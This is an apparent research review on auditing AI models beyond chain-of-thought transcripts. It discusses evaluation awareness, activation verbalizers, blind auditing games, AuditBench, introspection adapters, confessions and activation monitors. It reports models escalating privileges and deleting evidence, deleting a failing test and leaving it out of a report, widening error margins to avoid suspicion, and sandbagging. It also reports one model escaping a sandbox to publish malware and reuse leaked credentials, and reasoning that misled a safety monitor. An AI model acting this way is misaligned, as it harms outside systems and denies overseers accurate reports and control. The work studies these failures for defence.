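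In the same revision, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment results that a test with no observed failures does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should consider the results together with the model's evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The warning makes the claims more accurate, but the measurements still depend on text as much as before. OpenAI also reports how oversight gaming changes during training, partly because models may stop writing such reasoning legibly.

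Apollo Research had the same problem as an outside auditor. It tested a nearly final version of Astra in six environments over three days, and could see the chain of thought in only two of them. Statements that it was being tested appeared in Astra's chain of thought in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 27.7% at the second-highest setting. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it couldn't give a figure for Sol, which would have been the most relevant comparison.

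In Apollo's simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo still gave such low rates little weight, because awareness was high and testing time was short.

A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness would have to be hiding. Suppose that Astra always behaves well when it recognises a test and falsifies data at some rate *m* when it doesn't. Then:

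observed rate = (1 − *a*) × *m*

If Astra recognised 50.6% of these runs as tests, *m* would still be only 0.17% / 0.494, or about 0.34%. Astra would have to have recognised about 99.5% of the runs for *m* to be 36%, as bad as Sol. So the awareness that Astra wrote down can't account for the improvement on this task. Apollo's caution is still reasonable, because nobody knows how often Astra recognised a test without writing that down, and good results on one task are weak evidence about others.

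Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that were very hard to solve and where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside open-source projects, for example by inventing identities to win their developers' trust. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

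Astra often wrote that its environment might be a simulation, and it was. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that no one can get hurt, these results are much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. The institute hadn't yet established how much this suspicion influenced Astra's actions. It noted that other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly writing that parts of their environment were simulated.

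### What Anthropic found in Claude's activations

An auditor can look in a model's activations for suspicions that it doesn't write down. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when it examined the model's internal representations of being tested and suppressed them to see how its behaviour changed. Anthropic repeated the work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported it in more detail.

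Anthropic took its automated audits, in which one model plays a user and tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and removed those whose scenario or system prompt mentioned testing or monitoring. It then used an activation verbalizer to describe Mythos Preview's activations in words at the point where each reply begins, because the model often stores information about the coming reply there. A grader checked whether the description referred to a test, and whether the model's own text did.

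An auditor can miss a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. The model showed awareness of a test on 7.6% of turns, mostly without any sign of it in the text. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no awareness. The share of conversations affected is higher, since each has several turns. Anthropic found unspoken suspicion in about 29% of separate conversations.

In one case, Mythos Preview was playing a shopping assistant for an illegal online marketplace, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a safety evaluation. Someone reading only the transcript would have thought the model was refusing a request it took to be real. The refusal may still have been sincere, since a model can recognise a test and also object to selling uranium.

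The 29% figure is uncertain because verbalizers can invent details and a second language model had to interpret their output. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. One good reason to take the finding seriously is that the verbalizer detected suspicion in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real internal coding sessions. But ordinary coding is much less dramatic than an attempted uranium purchase, so this comparison doesn't show how often the verbalizer would raise a false alarm in a real emergency.

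Knowing that a suspicion exists doesn't tell an auditor whether it matters. To find out, Anthropic suppressed it and repeated the audits. The researchers recorded the model's activations on descriptions of an agent that recognises a test, and on matched descriptions of one that doesn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *v*, roughly the direction in which activations move when the model represents a test:

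*v* = mean(*h* | test recognised) − mean(*h* | test not recognised)

While the model worked, they subtracted a small multiple of this direction from its activations:

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

They did the same with directions for being monitored and for behaving differently when unobserved. They also tried random directions built from unrelated sentence pairs, because any interference with a network might change its behaviour.

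Suppressing the three test-related directions made Mythos Preview mention tests less and misbehave somewhat more. The largest change was in how readily it helped with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with those directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did normally. Anthropic describes the overall result as similar to that for previous models.

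This suggests that some of the model's good conduct in the audits depended on recognising a test, but probably not most of it. Anthropic suppressed the direction about as strongly as it could without producing strange output, but the model may still have had some suspicion that it was being tested. The direction may also represent more than the idea of a test. If it partly represents the idea that a request is a trap, for example, suppressing it could also increase misuse by making the model worse at noticing harmful requests. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, so the size of the effect may differ in the final one.

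### Signs of concealment and thoughts of a grader

Anthropic also examined runs in which early versions of Mythos Preview had broken rules. In these cases, the auditor already knew from the actions that something had gone wrong, and the model's activations gave evidence about why.

In one run, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to run code with greater privileges and designed that code to delete itself afterwards. According to a comment, the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, which is plausible. As the model ran the cleanup, a sparse autoencoder component that Anthropic associates with strategic manipulation became active, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". An auditor who saw only the comment might have accepted the innocent explanation.

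In another run, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database search and submitted it without saying so. It also widened its stated margin of error to seem less suspicious. Components related to cheating became active after the answer appeared but not when the model wrote the search, which supports the view that it found the answer by accident. The activations added less evidence about concealment, because the model had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

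A third run had no such admission. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that deleting a file is different from modifying it. Its final report didn't mention the deletion. The transcript contained nothing about grading, but on about 10% of tokens the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Anthropic had seen similar unspoken reasoning in the "No_macro_used" variable case.

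Anthropic did not test whether these representations of grading influenced what the model did. The instructions had mentioned that most of the reward came from passing the tests, so it is not very surprising that they appeared. The sparse autoencoder showed signs that the model knowingly broke rules, but no component for a grader. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to contain one, and trusts the verbalizer because its descriptions of a grader recurred so often. That is reasonable, but an auditor would have more confidence if both tools had found the same thing.

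Activations are also hard to read as evidence of intent. In one run, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords while a component for unsafe and risky code was active. Reducing that component stopped the search, as expected if the component was helping to cause it. But increasing it also reduced the search, because the model became more likely to refuse the task as unsafe. Anthropic thinks the component represents both the risky act and the fact that the act is bad. It can therefore be highly active when the model is about to do something dangerous or when it is about to stop.

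These runs came from early versions of the model, and clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Anthropic found none in the final model. The runs are useful mainly as examples of what internal evidence can add once an auditor knows where to look.

### When a readable transcript misleads

A chain of thought can also be long, clear and on topic and still lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion, as happened when Anthropic investigated an incident involving Claude Mythos 5.

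Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The model reached the real internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

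Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July, the company said the model appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

Anthropic changed its mind after testing the claim in several ways. In one test, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the original model's tool outputs one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs on only about 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies the question directly, while the original model didn't address it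 on 27% of its actions. But on the remaining 72%, the original model described what it saw as part of the simulation.

The researchers also returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, edited the preceding output to include stronger signs that it was on the real internet, and let the model continue. It wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, doubting that should have made it more cautious.

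The stated belief did have some effect, however. When a line of output stated outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Momentum also seemed to matter, since a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

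Mythos 5's answers to questions changed in ways the evidence didn't justify. Shortly after committing to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

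The evidence from activations was weaker. The model had explicitly described its surroundings as simulated on 234 actions. On 44 of these (19%), the verbalizer's description indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic also measured how closely the activations resembled those that usually come before words such as "probably" and "perhaps". The resemblance was slightly more common where the model was calling its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions) than in similar text (8.2%).

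Anthropic calls these internal findings inconclusive on their own. Some have an innocent explanation. For instance, the verbalizer sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing when the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the description may only have summarised that text. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it attributes the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness rather than a deliberate lie.

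A transcript of sincere but biased reasoning can mislead an auditor as much as a dishonest one. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since built simulated versions of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. This time it was right, so the tests can't fully distinguish a reckless model from one that recognizes the simulation.

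The transcript also misled the monitor. Anthropic replayed the incident through part of the monitoring system it uses to review past activity, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify them as harmless. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

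Removing the chain of thought would not always help. In another incident from the same set of exercises, an internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated companies and eventually wrote that it had recognised one of them as real. The same monitor would have flagged that run, but probably only because the model had described the harm, since the monitor found nothing to flag in the actions.

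## Can audits that do not depend on the transcript do the job?

An auditor who ignores the chain of thought can still talk to the model, watch what it does, search its training data and read its activations. To test how well these methods work, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it. In the largest comparison of auditing tools so far, the best one, which didn't use the model's internals, succeeded a little more than half the time.

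### The blind auditing game

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret habit or goal, and usually to deny having it. A second team investigates the model with the tools it is given and writes down what it thinks is wrong. The first team knows the truth, so it can score the answer.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a well-known game of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, an automated grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

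At least two of the techniques used on that model don't involve activations. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the model continues raw text with no chat format. Both can elicit information that a model has learned not to reveal in its replies as the assistant.

Three out of four is encouraging, but the game covered one model with one objective, and a human team can't play again once it knows the answer. In a second game, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained models to sandbag and another tried ten ways of detecting it, including prompting, probes on activations, and further training to bring out hidden ability. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these methods reliably identified the sandbagging models. OpenAI says it would probably fail to catch sandbagging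 in Astra.

### What AuditBench compared

AuditBench, which appeared in February 2026, uses 56 models instead of one, and an AI investigator that can start afresh each time instead of human teams. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta chat model that doesn't write a separate chain of thought, so the investigator has no reasoning transcript to read. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

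Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method that only showed it good denials or a harsher one that also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

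The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target in every condition, and in all but one it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With 16 runs per target model, each tool had 896 runs.

| Extra tool | Reads or alters activations? | Success rate |
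|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Overall, internal-state tools were no more effective than conversation. They helped with the easiest group, the document-trained models with milder secrecy training, where the five internal tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with harsher secrecy training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

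Individual cases vary more than these averages suggest. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about another model's activations). But it found the behaviour in 15 runs by forcing the reply to begin with words chosen by the helper model. For the bias towards Anthropic's staff, no internal tool helped. The investigator succeeded by having the model write the user's turn. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a hypothesis to test.

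Some of the internal tools produced good evidence that the investigator didn't use. One model wrote code that contained the expected test results instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed components related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger investigator might narrow it, so AuditBench probably understates what skilled auditors could do with the same tools.

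The benchmark is generous in other ways. Raw text completion found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups of document-trained models, which is less surprising given that those models learned their behaviour by completing documents. On conversation-trained models with harsher secrecy training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of twelve did worse. The investigator also had ten guesses, which is a lot. Because every model had a flaw, the success rate doesn't show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound model.

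### How much have newer tools improved?

Honesty steering did poorly more because of how the researchers built the tool than because of the idea. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a better-built version found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% for an investigator without steering. Raw text completion does about as well as the new version on the same models. The new result doesn't cover the conversation-trained models, where the other tools struggled most.

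Shenoy and colleagues instead had the model describe its own flaw. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small set of additional weights, the introspection adapter, so that every copy would describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model built on the same base. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter scored 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best internal one. Its lead would be only one point over the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues give for text completion.

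The adapter also did fairly well on a replica of the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The replica's answers revealed only 2 of its 52 habits without the adapter, but 16 with it. None of its answers revealed that the objective behind all the habits was to score well with a reward model, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

On the AI Security Institute's sandbagging models, 33.0% of the adapter's reports described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for other misaligned models that didn't sandbag. Earlier methods had found no signal, but this one is weak. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such report would raise that to only about 19%.

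The adapter also works less well when the model had the flaw before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours. When they added the behaviour after training the adapter, 22% to 26% of the reports described it, but only 8% to 10% did when the model already had it. A developer auditing its main model is often closer to the second situation, because it may have no earlier version it knows to be free of the flaw.

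An adapter that misses a real behaviour can still confidently report false ones. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an adapter on seven planted behaviours, with results ranging from near-perfect to zero. Where it never found the planted behaviour, more than 95% of its reports described behaviours the model didn't have. Their own method, which trains a separate adapter for each model on the data that produced the flaw, detected all seven behaviours and produced roughly half as many false reports. It suits a company that has fine-tuned a model on one small dataset and wants to know what the model learned. For a frontier model, whose training data are vast and mixed, it isn't obvious which data an auditor should use.

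### When does looking inside add anything?

A tool can seem valuable when it reveals only what good prompting would have elicited from the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to test whether tools reveal more than that. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. For example, a model might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A third of the models were trained to explain their real rule, a third were not trained to give an explanation, and a third were trained to give a false explanation based on other facts. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without one extra source of evidence, and had to predict the rest.

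*Pando* found that asking the model worked at least as well as every internal tool when the model's explanations were true. When they were missing or false, tools that trace how strongly each input affected the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other methods gave no reliable benefit. The analysis suggests this is because those three methods mostly picked up what the input was about, and only the tracing tools picked up what the decision depended on.

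*Pando* also gives an upper limit on what any internal tool can add. Let *Y* be the model's decision in a new case *X*, *D* the decisions already seen, *V* the model's explanation, and *W* the output of the tool. Then the best achievable gain in accuracy is limited as follows:

gain from *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

*I* is the information the tool adds about the decision beyond what the auditor already has from the examples and the explanation. If *I* is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the tool can improve accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, the tool adds no information and cannot improve accuracy. Internal tools can therefore be most useful when the text is least trustworthy, and a fair test of them requires models whose text is misleading.

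The gains in *Pando* were small even though the rules were simple and the answers exact, which is a bad sign for real audits. But the way the researchers trained the models may have made some of the tools look worse than they are.

### Do planted flaws flatter the auditor?

In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace asked in *How to Train Your Model Organism* whether models with planted flaws are realistic enough for testing auditing methods. They gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases in answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on which answer to choose, not how to explain it. An AI auditor then investigated each of 163 such models three times, and a judge scored its conclusions from 1 to 5.

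Wang and colleagues also measured how often each model's step-by-step reasoning openly used the bias when the model gave the biased answer. An auditor working from text alone mostly found the bias in the models that stated it. The correlation between how often models disclosed the bias and how well the auditor did was 0.79, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

This makes good results from talking to test models less reassuring, because a real flaw might not be as easy to find as a planted one that the model readily states. It also means an audit can avoid using a reasoning model's separate chain of thought and still depend on how readily the model explains itself. If newer models disclose less in all their text, conversation-based audits will get harder too.

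The internal tools did not reliably solve this problem. All three helped with the race bias, which was the easiest to find overall, but steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on the age bias, which was the hardest.

Planted flaws can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method because the originals had lost some of their ability to chat and reason normally. One internal tool, the logit lens, reads a middle layer as though it were the last. The more general ability a model regained, the more useful this tool became for recovering the model's rule. The logit lens may therefore have done poorly in *Pando* partly because the models were damaged. These results are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that restoring a model's abilities improves audits.

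Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in AuditBench. Narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, whereas a flaw that emerges over a long training run might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. These success rates are therefore useful for comparing tools under particular conditions, but not for estimating how often an audit of Astra or Claude would find a real flaw.

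### How good are confessions?

OpenAI named confessions as one alternative to chain-of-thought monitoring, and they don't need a written chain of thought. To test them, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one, which might fool a careless grader. In its confession, it listed the rule and reported breaking it.

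OpenAI also trained a model using a weak, easily fooled judge to grade both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure to comply. This matters because a confession is most useful when the developer's other graders have failed.

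If the model had broken an instruction in 20% of runs, for example, the 4.4% of runs with an unconfessed violation would mean that it failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI says almost all the misses came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to recognise its mistake. That is somewhat reassuring for an auditor looking for deception, but OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computing power and data.

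A contributor to the forum discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that confessions work least well when the stakes are highest. A judge can easily check an admission, but checking a model's claim that everything is fine, or that it did only something minor wrong, is as hard as checking the original work. Confessions may therefore be honest only while models are bad at predicting which lies they can get away with. The weak-judge experiment is some evidence against this, but the model in it had not learned to pretend it had done nothing wrong, and a more capable model might.

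It is also unclear whether honest reporting lasts through further training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes disclosure of failures as unstable under reinforcement learning, but its controlled experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

A confession also covers only an answer the model has already given, while an alignment audit has to judge what the model would do in other situations. Models are poor at predicting this themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict how often they would give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, and compared the predictions with what they did. The correlation was 0.04, close to zero. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave produced predictions that were at least as accurate, with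 a correlation of 0.28. Larger models did no better.

Confessions are therefore best suited to finding where a model broke rules in finished work, including work that left no useful transcript. They can't replace an investigation of the model's general tendencies.

### What activation monitoring can and can't do yet

The activation classifiers that OpenAI added with GPT-5.6 target cyber abuse, which is easier to detect than a model's hidden motives. A developer can collect plenty of real requests to write malware or break into a server, and a person can label them by reading them. For hidden motives, the developer needs examples in which it knows the motive, and these mostly come from models with planted flaws or models acting on instructions.

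Sheshadri and colleagues note that probes have detected when models with a planted trigger were about to act on it. But probes were also among the methods that failed on the AI Security Institute's sandbagging models.

A monitor can be useful despite such limits, because an alert only has to justify a closer look at the run. Auditors also need to be able to rely on a probe's negative results, but so far these are weak evidence unless someone has shown that the probe detects the relevant kind of motive in the kind of model being audited. Activations are therefore more useful at present for directing an investigation than for clearing a model of suspicion.

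### Three objections to internal evidence

Many researchers worry that internal readings need interpretation and that nobody can check the result. If a verbalizer describes a fear of being caught, there is usually no independent record of what the model feared. Planted flaws provide such a record, with the drawbacks described above. Auditors can also test what the reading predicts. *Would this change your answer?* scores an explanation by whether it helps a second model predict how the first will respond when something in the prompt changes. The prediction is checked against the first model's actual response, so no one has to plant a flaw. An auditor can also suppress the representation and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with evaluation awareness. Both tests can show that a description is wrong, but neither proves that it is right in every detail.

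Activations, like transcripts, could lose their value as evidence, because a model trained against an internal monitor might learn to hide things from it. The remedy is again to keep the monitor out of the reward, which developers have already found hard to do with text.

The evidence largely supports the third objection, that OpenAI has no promising replacement for the chain of thought. Tools that examine a model's internals do worse than well-designed conversations with the model in the broadest test, and they add a few points in the test built to show their advantage. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has said he doesn't expect strong, working interpretability within a year. He added that internal methods might overtake chain-of-thought monitors in that time simply because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value.

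The tools are new, though, and some of their failures were engineering problems. Honesty steering went from harmful to highly effective on the same set of models within months. The lack of a finished replacement can be used to criticize OpenAI, but it is also a reason for the company to call for audits that don't rely on chain of thought. It is a stronger argument against relying on the alternatives now, before anyone has shown that they work on flaws that weren't deliberately planted.

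### Would alternatives make it easier to give up readable reasoning?

Looping activations more times before each token may save a lot of computing power, and training may work better if graders can see the reasoning. A developer who wanted to do either could argue that interpretability will soon make the transcript unnecessary. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, complained in September 2026 that people were making this claim too often. Even though his own field would supply the replacement, he called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability.

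Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued publicly that the chain of thought was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, and that efforts to make models understandable should go far beyond it, although he considered protecting it worthwhile. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, while it is still useful and nothing can replace it. A developer can accept both arguments by keeping the reasoning readable now while building other methods to rely on in the long term.

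There are practical reasons to keep both kinds of audit. In *Pando*, a true explanation helped as much as any internal tool, and it takes far less work to read. Text also makes internal evidence easier to interpret. An auditor often recognises concealment because the activations suggest one motive and the text gives another, and that comparison is impossible if the model writes nothing. A board member or regulator can also check a plan in plain English without trusting the people who built the internal tools.

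Proposals for safety cases suggest how to decide when the transcript is enough. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* asks the developer to show both that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning and that a monitor would catch the dangerous things it can do only with written reasoning. The transcript is then used as evidence for some dangers, and other evidence has to cover the rest. Going by Astra's results, developers can rely on the chain of thought to detect a long secret calculation, because the monitor caught it every time, but they need other evidence to detect a deliberately wrong answer to an exam question.

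As models do more without writing out their reasoning, the second group grows, and developers have to show that the other methods can catch more. The same standard makes it harder to use those methods as an excuse to stop keeping the reasoning readable, which is what worries Nanda. A developer would first have to show that its internal tools catch what the chain-of-thought monitor caught, on models whose flaws the tools' builders didn't choose.
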